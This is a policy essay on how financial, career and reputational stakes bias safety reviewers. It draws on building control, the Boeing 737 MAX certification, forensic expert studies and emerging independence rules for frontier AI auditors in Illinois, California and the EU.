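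A private inspector who finds serious faults has a further reason to hesitate. She cannot issue a formal notice to stop or correct the work, so if formal action is needed, she must hand the project back to the council and lose the client. The Building Control Independent Panel heard that some firms may delay this step to protect their commercial relationships, and it proposed letting private firms issue these notices. An inspector could then act without giving up the job, but while clients can still choose their inspector, they may not hire her again if she does.

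In the long run, the panel wants new public bodies to assign inspectors according to competence, capacity and risk, with set fees. Private firms could still do the inspections. During the transition, clients could state a preference, but the public body would make the final choice.

The Building Safety Act 2022 had already removed the choice of inspector for higher-risk buildings, such as tall blocks of flats, but most other work still follows the old arrangement. In May 2026 the UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) accepted the panel's overall diagnosis and promised further analysis and, where required, consultation. According to the text reproduced in *Building Control Independent Panel* (2026), by SOCOTEC Building Control, a private inspection firm with an interest in the result, the government also accepted the principle that commercial incentives should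 not affect regulatory decisions. In UK Parliament's *Sewers* (2026), a minister answering a question about drains on 20 October 2026 said that a full response to the recommendations would come "in due course". She also pointed to £55 million for the building control workforce, which should help with competence but does not change who chooses the inspector.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, because it leaves the stake in place and relies on readers to allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make matters worse. In the study, students saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and estimated its value, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

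Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimators did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when the researchers disclosed it. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, and they did worse than without disclosure while the advisers did better.

The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. A safety reviewer who discloses that the developer is her largest client could react either way, and her readers would not know how much to discount her verdict.

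The students, however, had no professional reputation to lose, and the estimators could not look for another adviser. A regulator who learns of a stake can refuse the reviewer or order a second review. Disclosure may also discourage people from acquiring a stake. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could decline a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure is therefore more useful before an appointment, while the regulator can still choose someone else, than after the review is finished.

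### Assignment by a third party

When someone other than the developer chooses the reviewer, the reviewer's chance of future work no longer depends on pleasing the developer. In the renewal example, her probability of getting five more years would be the same after either verdict, so she would no longer have £500,000 at stake. The developer could still offer her consulting work or a job, so the rules for assigning reviewers also need to cover such offers.

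Random assignment suited Gujarat because many firms could measure the same pollutants. A frontier AI model might have only three or four competent reviewers, each with different skills, and drawing lots could pick one who lacked the skills for a particular review. The English panel's plan to match inspectors to projects by competence avoids this, but gives more discretion to whoever does the matching. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when a reviewer needs a lot of time to learn about a client. A fixed term would work for this, provided neither side could end it because of a verdict.

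The body that assigns reviewers may also prefer a particular verdict. If it wants quick approvals, reviewers will learn that strict colleagues receive fewer assignments. Reviewers will then have a stake in pleasing that body, which may affect every review in the industry rather than just one company's.

### Pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from all the developers and uses it to pay for their reviews. For AI, Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would both select and pay the assessors. They suggest each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

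A contribution set by a formula is better than a voluntary one, because a company cannot reduce it after a rejection. Koivula and Tlaie would start with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, which would bring in the first members and some of the money. That may be the quickest way to begin, but if companies could leave the fund freely, its managers would have reason to avoid assessors who might drive companies away. A legal duty to contribute would remove the threat of companies leaving.

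### Public funding

A government can pay for reviews from taxes, so that the reviewer receives nothing from the developer. Her salary then gives her no stake in the verdict as long as her employer has none. That condition failed at Grenfell Tower, where the council was responsible for both the building and its inspection. A government may also want a system approved if it has promised rapid growth in AI or is buying the system.

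Public bodies can also struggle to keep competent staff. The English panel heard that local government pay scales prevent councils from matching the salaries private inspection firms offer, and that councils often absorb inspection fees into their general budgets. A state reviewer of AI would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world.

Public control can create other conflicts. The Grenfell inquiry wanted the new construction regulator to test and certify building products. According to *The Built Environment*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government refused because the regulator would then set the rules and police its own compliance with them. Private companies will therefore continue to do this work, although the inquiry heavily criticised that system. A separate public testing body might have avoided both problems, though at greater expense.

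### Mandatory insurance

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as the beginning of the first TÜV. When an inspector works for the insurer, her employer has to pay the claim if she approves an unsafe boiler and it explodes.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers put their own capital behind their risk assessments. The essay offers this as an alternative to plans for governments to license private organisations to certify developers, which it criticises because developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers.

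An invented example shows the attraction. Suppose an insurer charges £20 million for a year's cover and would have to pay £1 billion if the system caused a disaster. If p is the probability of a disaster, its expected profit in millions of pounds is

20 − 1,000p

An insurer that charges £20 million to cover a £1 billion loss expects to make money only if the probability of a disaster is below 2%. If it believes the risk is 5%, it expects to lose £30 million by providing cover. An auditor who approved the same system for a flat fee would lose nothing directly if the disaster happened. Developers could still look for a lenient insurer, but leniency would cost that insurer money.

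An insurer still has a stake in the verdict, because it earns the £20 million only if it agrees to provide cover. It can also cover a riskier system by charging more. If it believes the risk is 5%, it could charge £60 million and expect a profit of £10 million, so a rich developer could buy cover for a dangerous system. The high premium would give the developer a reason to make the system safer, but it would not keep the system out of use. Somebody other than the insurer must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable.

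The insurer's incentive to be accurate also stops at the policy limit. Suppose the disaster would do £10 billion of damage, but the policy still pays only £1 billion. At a risk of 1.5%, the insurer expects a profit of £5 million, while the expected total damage is £150 million. A higher limit would help only if the insurer had the money to pay, and it cannot lose more than it owns. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, where the worst possible accidents are the main reason for the review.

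Liability insurance pays only for harm that the developer is legally responsible for, so the law also affects how much an insurer can lose. Koivula and Tlaie consider strong liability laws necessary for this reason, and warn that AI's potentially global risks are harder to insure than a car maker's. Accidents may also be too rare for insurers to correct their mistakes quickly. A manager who earns a bonus on this year's premiums may have left before a claim arrives.

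Insurance could still give the reviewer a client with reason to want an accurate assessment, as long as the insurer can afford the potential losses. An insurer that hired an engineer for a flat fee would lose money if she underestimated the risk and lose business if she exaggerated it. For losses too large for the insurer to cover, it would have little more reason than the developer to want bad news.

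## Career and reputational stakes

An engineer who reviews systems for a fixed salary and owns no shares in the developer may still expect her verdict to affect her career. Her managers can take the verdict into account when they set her pay, rank her against her colleagues, promote her or dismiss her, and a future employer can also treat her better after one verdict than after another.

Small career penalties can give a reviewer a large financial stake in the verdict. Suppose an engineer earns £80,000 a year, and her manager makes her next pay rise two percentage points smaller because she rejected a system. She loses £1,600 in the first year. Later rises are usually percentages of her current salary, so she loses at least £32,000 over 20 years. Suppose the manager also lowers her in the ranking the company uses to decide whom to lay off. If this raises her chance of losing her job from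 2% to 10%, and losing it would cost her £100,000, her expected loss grows by £8,000. An engineer who expects both penalties after a rejection has a stake of about £40,000 in approving, although nobody has threatened her and the manager can explain both decisions as ordinary judgements of performance.

A reviewer at a government agency may hope to work for a developer. If a lenient record raises her chance of a job there from 10% to 30%, and the job would pay £80,000 a year more for five years, her stake in leniency is 0.2 × 5 × £80,000 = £80,000. A developer may instead want to hire people who have shown they can find faults, in which case her prospects depend on her skill and she has a reason to be accurate.

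### Boeing engineers who act for the regulator

US law has allowed the government to delegate parts of aircraft certification since the 1920s. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's own employees make some of the agency's findings. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. This gives the FAA access to expertise it would struggle to hire.

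The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, describes the scheme. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009, and its ODA unit now has more than 1,000 members. A unit member acting for the FAA is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give her enough authority to do the work and keep her other duties from interfering with it. But Boeing still employs and pays her. Her position is much like that of the train maker's engineer in the earlier example, whose independence depended on how well the company protected her.

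The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX describes a 2016 survey, taken before the aircraft's crashes, of Boeing engineers who served as FAA representatives. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The second figure comes closer to measuring a stake in the verdict, because it concerns what the engineers thought would happen to them.

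### The 737 MAX inquiries

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, new flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

In September 2020, the House committee blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty technical assumptions, its managers for not being open enough and the FAA for supervising Boeing too loosely, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). AirInsight, a trade publication, quotes the committee's view that the oversight structure created "inherent conflicts of interest". In several cases, Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had failed to give it important safety information, though some had raised concerns inside the company. The committee's majority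 staff wrote the report, so it was not bipartisan.

The FAA convened aviation regulators from several countries, who concluded in October 2019 that delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stayed closely involved. But they found that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and they reported signs of undue pressure on members of the Boeing unit that did the delegated work.

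Neither inquiry proves that an engineer approved MCAS to protect her career. Some of the worst mistakes were technical, such as the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and correct it. The survey of perceived pressure shows that many of the engineers doubted the protection the law gave them, but it can't show which approvals would have been different without that pressure. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA also sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on unit members (Claims Journal, 2020).

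The committee also criticized the FAA's managers for overruling the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios. The experts were on government salaries, but Boeing could still influence the outcome because their managers could set their verdicts aside.

### Retaliation through pay and furlough ranking

In 2020 Congress barred manufacturers' supervisors from interfering with ODA unit members' work for the FAA, and required the agency to approve the engineers in these units. Boeing separated the administration of its ODA unit from its design engineers and business units in 2021. A year later it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral person unit members could go to with concerns.

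Congress also ordered the expert review, for which an FAA-appointed panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". Some unit members told the panel that their managers had treated them differently, or had changed their assignments without being asked, after they raised concerns about interference. Others said they had not received an expected rise after raising safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibited retaliation.

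Even under the new reporting lines, some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Boeing audited each engineer's work for the FAA every year, and one of the assessors could be the company supervisor who controlled that engineer's pay and career path. FAA staff also told the panel about agreements between Boeing and FAA managers that overruled the agency's oversight team and the unit members without consulting them.

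Interviews are good evidence that engineers fear retaliation, but weaker evidence of how often it happens. The panel couldn't tell whether Boeing's reforms had worked, because Boeing gave it no figures on their effects. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees before their interviews, which may have made those employees more guarded.

In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking the completion of each. In April 2024 the engineers' union claimed that Boeing had retaliated against two engineers, one of whom had left while the other had filed a formal complaint. Boeing called the allegations unsubstantiated (Bloomberg, 2024). In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. It also let the company resume issuing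 some of the final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787. The agency had taken back that work after the crashes and later production faults.

These changes give the FAA more say over who joins the unit and how Boeing treats them, but Boeing still controls the engineers' pay. A supervisor can punish an engineer with a slightly smaller pay rise, which is hard to distinguish from an honest opinion of her work.

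### Job protection and its cost in recruitment

Four measures can reduce a career stake. Each affects how easily a client can recruit and keep good reviewers.

| Measure | Stake it reduces | Effect on recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a job with the developer | Deters experts with well-paid alternatives |
| Fixed term without renewal | Fear of dismissal and hope of reappointment | Deters people who want a permanent career |
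| Protected pay | Fear of smaller rises | Attracts people who value security, but cannot reward the best |
| Outside appeal | Fear of retaliation in general | Should help, if applicants believe that it works |

A cooling-off period bars a reviewer from working for the developer for some time after the review. US law applies a version of this to company auditors. An audit firm must give up a client if someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief financial officer within a year.

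Making a reviewer wait a year before she joins an AI company can cost her a lot of money. If she earns £90,000 a year and could earn £240,000 at the company, spending that year in another £90,000 job loses her £150,000. To make up for this over a three-year appointment, her employer would have to pay her an extra £50,000 a year, more than half her salary. She would still have a stake in the verdict, because the company could hire her once the year was over. If reviewers who come from the industry must have left it at least two years ago, their knowledge of a fast-moving technology will be two years old.

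A fixed term works best when it is long and the reviewer cannot serve a second one. The head of the GAO, for example, serves a single 15-year term and cannot be reappointed. A three-year term would give a reviewer much less freedom, since she would soon be looking for another job, quite possibly with a company whose system she was reviewing. But with a long term, a client may be unable to replace a reviewer whose expertise is out of date.

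A reviewer's pay is protected when nobody who cares about the verdict can cut her salary or hold back her rises. The US Constitution gives federal judges part of this protection by forbidding Congress to reduce their pay while they are in office. A published pay scale could give reviewers similar protection, though it would also prevent the employer from rewarding the best of them. Boeing has offered unit members incentive pay to recruit and keep them. Extra pay for belonging to the unit can increase a member's stake in the verdict if the company can remove her, so such pay is safer when someone else controls membership.

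An outside appeal lets the reviewer take her case to someone her employer doesn't control. Employees of US aviation companies can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement and back pay. This helps an engineer who loses her job more than one who gets a 1% rise instead of 3%, because dismissal is much easier to prove. Internal complaints may not get an independent hearing. The FAA's expert panel found that a manager at Boeing could end up investigating a report from within his or her own chain of command.

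Recruitment is already difficult. The panel heard that experienced people were leaving Boeing's unit without being replaced, and that the FAA's oversight staff had a similar problem. The panel did not test how stronger protection would affect staffing. Protected pay and a credible appeal are probably the best first steps, because they also make the job more attractive. A long cooling-off period may leave a client with reviewers who have no stake in the verdict but cannot judge the system.

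### Four ways reputation can matter

A reviewer can have a reputation at stake for several reasons:

- She approved the same design earlier.
- She has published a position on the question.
- She feels loyal to the side that hired her.
- She has a name for being accurate.

Only a name for accuracy rewards her for being right. The other three favour a particular answer, whatever the evidence.

A reviewer who approved a braking system last year will find it awkward to reject the same system this year. In the threshold model, if the embarrassment counts as 1 for her, it raises her approval threshold from 0.1 to 0.2. NASA's managers faced a similar difficulty because of their earlier decisions about foam. A previous rejection creates the opposite stake, because approving an unchanged system would suggest that she had been too strict. The embarrassment is much smaller if new evidence has appeared,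 because she can then change her verdict without admitting a mistake.

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, often needs authors who have run trials on the treatment in question, so it limits their role in reviewing their own work. Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, explain that such an author may not extract data from her own trial, judge its quality or decide whether to include it, but may do other work on the review. A railway could similarly let last year's reviewer explain the braking system to the new team but have someone else judge it.

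A published position is harder to deal with, because experts are supposed to publish. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, England's health guidance body, NICE, has counted a clear opinion about whether a treatment works as a personal interest if someone reached it in a research project. By that standard, the people who have studied a treatment most closely are the most likely to have an interest to declare.

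A scientist who becomes famous for being right can find it harder to be right again. The Australian obstetrician William McBride became famous for discovering that the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. He then became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did too, and lost his medical licence for falsifying data to prove it. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues treat him as an extreme case of attachment to a theory, and most scientists with strong opinions never falsify anything.

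### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested directly whether forensic experts favor the side that hires them. Real court cases cannot settle the question, because lawyers look for experts likely to agree with them. If the prosecution's experts give higher estimates of risk, the prosecution may have chosen experts who already tended to give high estimates.

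The researchers therefore assigned the sides themselves. They recruited experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering free training in exchange for paid consulting work. They gave 108 of them the same files on convicted offenders, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert received $400 and spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer from the supposed client, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

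The experts scored the offenders on two standard measures of risk. One was the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, on which experts judge traits such as a lack of remorse and give a score of up to 40. In the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups scored alike.

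The other measure, Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective checklist. This suggests that loyalty has more effect when experts have more freedom to interpret.

Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. Pacific Standard reports that even then the experts did not see the problem. The accountants and valuation agents in earlier experiments also leaned towards their clients, but Murrie and Boccaccini's experts did so in their own profession, on real files, and believed the work was genuine.

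The experiment doesn't completely isolate loyalty, because an expert may have hoped the same lawyer would hire her again, which would be a financial stake. It also had no group working for a neutral court, so we can't tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. As with the law students in Spamann's experiment, many of the experts may have had no bias. Still, a flat fee and a quarter of an hour with a lawyer were enough to make the two groups' scores differ.

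### A name for being accurate

A reviewer who wants people to trust her next verdict has a good reason to get this one right. But accuracy only helps her reputation if other people find out whether she was right, and they seldom learn that a rejected system was safe. Concern for her reputation therefore also gives her a reason to reject too often.

It also takes many verdicts to establish a reputation. Suppose one reviewer is right 95% of the time and another 85%. Over 20 verdicts, the better reviewer makes one mistake on average, but the other has about an 18% chance of making at most one. Outsiders who saw 20 verdicts from each could easily confuse the two, even if they knew which verdicts were wrong. For a system that might cause one disaster in a decade, they would know much less.

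A regulator may admire a reviewer for finding faults, while developers who choose their own reviewers may prefer someone easy to work with. If people cannot check a verdict, they may judge it by whether other experts agree, which gives the reviewer a reason to go along with the majority. A reputation for accuracy is most useful where someone repeats a sample of her work and publishes the results. The back-checks in Gujarat repeated a sample of pollution auditors' work.

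### Critics and enthusiasts

Someone who has spent ten years praising a technology or warning that it is dangerous may lose face, followers or funding if her verdict contradicts that position. The definition of independence applies equally to supporters and critics.

Lenzer (2016), in *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had rejected advisers who raised concerns about the safety of drugs and devices, but could not name one it had removed for enthusiasm about a product. If a field has four critics, four enthusiasts and two people with no known position, removing only the critics leaves four enthusiasts out of six. Each decision may look reasonable by itself, but the resulting panel leans heavily towards approval.

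An unpaid expert can look more biased than a paid one. In 2005 a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, ruled on a smoker's claim against Imperial Tobacco. He thought the company's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had devoted their careers to research on smoking.

Having a belief (p in the threshold model) is different from having a stake in it (b). An engineer who has studied a braking system and rejects it because she thinks it 30% likely to be unsafe is acting on p, as a reviewer should. She has a stake only if she would lose something by changing her mind. A client can ask what evidence would change her verdict and whether she has changed her mind in public before. A critic who leads a campaign against the system probably has more to lose than one who published a single cautious paper.

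### Whether beliefs count as conflicts of interest

Scholars of medical ethics disagree about whether beliefs count as conflicts of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that most do not. They offer three rules of thumb for recognising a conflict: it can, at least in theory, be eliminated; it biases people in a consistent direction; and its influence can extend beyond one person.

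Shares in a drug company meet all three criteria for a conflict of interest, because a researcher can sell them, they give her a reason to favour the company's drug, and company money can affect a whole field. Bero and Grundy think a researcher's training and convictions don't meet the criteria, because she cannot get rid of them. A scientist who wants fame can also seek it on either side of a question. Personal relationships can still create conflicts, because people usually favour their friends and an employer can remove the conflict by changing someone's duties.

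Bero and Grundy also worry that if a broader definition makes every belief a conflict, conflicts will seem unavoidable, and institutions may settle for disclosing financial ties that they ought to remove. Organisations can also use the label to exclude people with relevant experience. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of the FDA's recusals for "intellectual" conflicts, in which every recusal led to a decision that favoured industry.

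Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that there is no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts. Research in psychology suggests that people respond to approval and status as well as to money. These rewards often come together, since a promotion brings both money and status, and drug companies both pay doctors and flatter them as experts.

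Wiersma and colleagues also argue that beliefs affect more than individuals. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left African-American men with syphilis untreated out of scientific curiosity. Religious views about embryos restricted stem cell research in several countries. If institutions have treated people with strong beliefs unfairly, Wiersma and colleagues think the institutions should scrutinize financial and non-financial interests equally, rather than ignore the non-financial ones. For example, a committee member with an illness that a new drug might treat could declare the illness, join the discussion and have limited voting rights.

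There is better evidence on the effects of financial interests than on those of non-financial ones. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues found only a few observational studies of non-financial interests, which varied in quality and were rarely repeated. The size of the effects is therefore uncertain, but this doesn't show that they are small. In one study of 200 clinical trials, 57% disclosed financial interests and only 4% disclosed non-financial ones, so researchers may have had little data on the latter.

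Bero and Grundy's second rule is less convincing for choosing a safety reviewer than for science as a whole. Scientists' ambitions may point in different directions across a field, but a client appointing a particular campaigner can predict which way that person's will point. Two other reputational interests, self-review and loyalty to the developer, pass their test fairly easily, because their direction is predictable and a client can avoid them by appointing someone else or changing who does the hiring. Bero and Grundy are more persuasive on how to respond to beliefs, because a client that excludes everyone with an opinion will exclude many of the competent candidates.

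The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021), which covers the expert committees that advise the US government and others, treats strong views and financial conflicts separately. Someone with a strong view may serve if they are open to evidence that could change it, though the committee may then need a member with the opposite view. Someone with a financial conflict may not serve unless the Academies can find nobody with the necessary expertise who is available and has no conflict. The Academies must then disclose the conflict publicly.

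Under the rules on money, a current consulting contract with an affected company disqualifies a candidate, but one that ended last month only has to be disclosed, along with any others from the previous five years. Members must also disclose what they have published on the central question in that time. Allowing past contracts and jobs keeps former employees available, at some risk, since a recent employee may still have friends at the company or hope to return. Other members of a committee of 12 can offset that risk, but a railway that hires a single reviewer has nobody to balance her.

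### Recusal, mixed panels and methods fixed in advance

Recusal removes a person from a decision in which she has a stake. It suits financial stakes and reviews of one's own work, where another expert can usually take over. It works poorly for beliefs, partly because whoever chooses which people to exclude can shape the verdict. Partial recusal, as at Cochrane, loses less expertise.

A mixed panel includes people with opposing stakes. Suppose an enthusiast approves a system if she thinks it is less than 20% likely to be unsafe, while a reviewer with no stake requires less than 10% and a critic less than 5%. If all three think a system is 15% likely to be unsafe, only the enthusiast votes to approve it. At 7%, only the critic votes to reject it. When the three agree about the risk, the majority always sides with the reviewer who has no stake. But if a second enthusiast replaced that reviewer,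 the panel would approve the 15% system, so whoever appoints the panel has a great deal of power over its decisions.

Panel members also learn from each other, since a critic has good reason to look for evidence that an enthusiast would overlook. A verdict against a reviewer's own stake is unusually informative. The enthusiast rejects a system only if she thinks it at least 20% likely to be unsafe, whereas the reviewer with no stake rejects it at 10%. The drawback is that a panel needs three competent people instead of one.

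Bero and Grundy give the example of a research funding panel that combines a range of perspectives with recusal. Candidates write statements about their views and backgrounds, which the organisers use to choose the members. The chair has no financial conflicts, fewer than half of the members have any, and those members leave the room when the panel discusses an application that affects them.

If a reviewer writes down the tests, calculations and passing results before she sees the data, any bias she has is less able to affect the analysis. The forensic experiment supports this indirectly, since the bias was smaller on the measure with more factual items. In the Brumadinho case, critics allege that engineers changed their calculation method after the dam fell short. A recorded plan would have made such a change obvious.

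Even when the calculation is set in advance, a reviewer who can choose how to report the result can still bias it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators who used the Static-99R, the more factual of the two measures. Evaluators can compare a score with different groups of offenders and over different periods, and those who usually worked for the prosecution tended to choose the options that made the risk look highest. Evaluators were not assigned to sides at random, so prosecutors may have given more work to those who were already strict. Even so, the finding is a good reason to set the form of the report in advance, along with the tests.

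A reviewer with a stake can also write a lenient plan, so someone else should approve it before the results arrive. No plan anticipates every hazard. If the signalling software fails in a way nobody expected, the reviewer must be free to investigate, provided she records what she changed and why.

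## How laws and standards for frontier AI define an independent reviewer

As of October 2026, no US state required AI companies to hire an outside auditor for their safety work. Illinois will do so from 2028, and California, the European Union and evaluators themselves have also described who should review frontier AI. They call for technical competence and some independence from the company, but under most of their definitions the reviewer still has something to gain from a favourable verdict.

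### Laws, voluntary standards and bills

The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Its audit rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must hire a third party for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement. Those laws only require companies to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

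The Illinois auditor judges whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. Each company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. But the company chooses the thresholds in that plan, so an auditor could correctly find that it had complied even if the thresholds were too lenient.

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the legislature's record, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. The Senate had agreed to the final version by 37 votes to none on 30 August. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also lists the bill as a new law. AI Frontiers wrote that it had failed, but that essay appeared before the final vote. A companion bill, AB 1405, also became law, according to the Californian news outlet KION.

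The essay was also describing an earlier version of SB 813. Under that version, a court would have presumed that a company whose AI had harmed someone had taken reasonable care if a private organisation had certified the system. The legislature removed that presumption, so an audit is now relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The change also reduces the pressure on reviewers, because a company has less reason to push for a lenient verdict when a certificate is less valuable to it.

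SB 813 gives a California state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

The other texts in use, including the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, are voluntary. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. The third version of Anthropic's own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has been in effect since February 2026. It calls for outside reviewers who know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of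 interest, but Anthropic can change the policy.

According to AI Frontiers, members of the House of Representatives introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. If Congress passed it, it could replace the Illinois audit for some companies, because Illinois lets a company follow a federal law instead if the state has designated that law's audit requirements as at least substantially equivalent to its own. A federal law that defined independence weakly might therefore not qualify.

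According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court. Under both this scheme and the federal bill, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers.

### How the texts test competence

Under the Illinois Act, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The experience requirement applies to the firm, not the people it assigns to a particular audit. An accounting firm whose only two AI safety experts left last year could still claim the experience, though it would also have to show that it could do the audit without them. The audit report must list everyone involved, so readers may notice if the experts were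 missing.

California's test could be stricter, because the state will examine auditors before it designates them. An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", but has yet to decide how much is sufficient. The working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge should be useful, but they will also be advising on who is fit to review their employers.

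Unlike the rules in either state, the EU Code covers tests of the models themselves. It specifies when a company must obtain an independent assessment, according to Koivula and Tlaie. Companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" should also give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). A company can go without an outside evaluator if it has searched for a qualified one and found none. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies a reason not to search hard.

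Competent reviewers also need access to the evidence. The Illinois auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the company may require her to read them on its premises and limit her notes and copies. Those limits protect trade secrets, but they could stop her from repeating a long calculation.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone got around them. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report, so that readers can tell whether it had enough access to support a reassuring result.

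### Fees, renewals and financial interests

The texts are most consistent on contingent fees. Illinois and California both rule out payment that depends on the results, and SecureBio refuses it under AEF-1. California also limits designated organisations to "reasonable market rates", which prevents a company from paying so much for an ordinary review that the reviewer is afraid to lose the next one.

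Under the Illinois Act, a company may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, so neither can own a stake in the other. But the Act doesn't define the term. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets the rule as barring any financial interest except payment for the audit. A consulting contract would then disqualify an auditor, whereas on a narrower reading only ownership or something similar would count.

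It is also unclear how the rule applies to individual auditors' investments. The rule refers to the AI company and the "third party" that the company hires, which will usually be a firm. If an engineer at the audit firm owns shares in the AI company, the firm may still have no financial interest in it. The Act separately requires the audit report to disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved, so the drafters apparently expected some conflicts to remain.

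The Illinois Act does little to limit the auditor's stake in being rehired. An AI company chooses its auditor, needs an audit every year and may change firms after an unfavourable report. A court seems unlikely to treat the hope of another contract as a "financial interest", because hardly any paid auditor would then qualify.

California requires designated organisations to have "no operational or management dependence" on the company under review. This mainly tests organisational separation. An organisation that earns 90% of its income from one AI company, but has its own managers and offices, would have a good case that it met this rule. A separate criterion requires the organisation to ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. The agency could use that criterion to limit dependence on one client, or it could ask only for a written policy.

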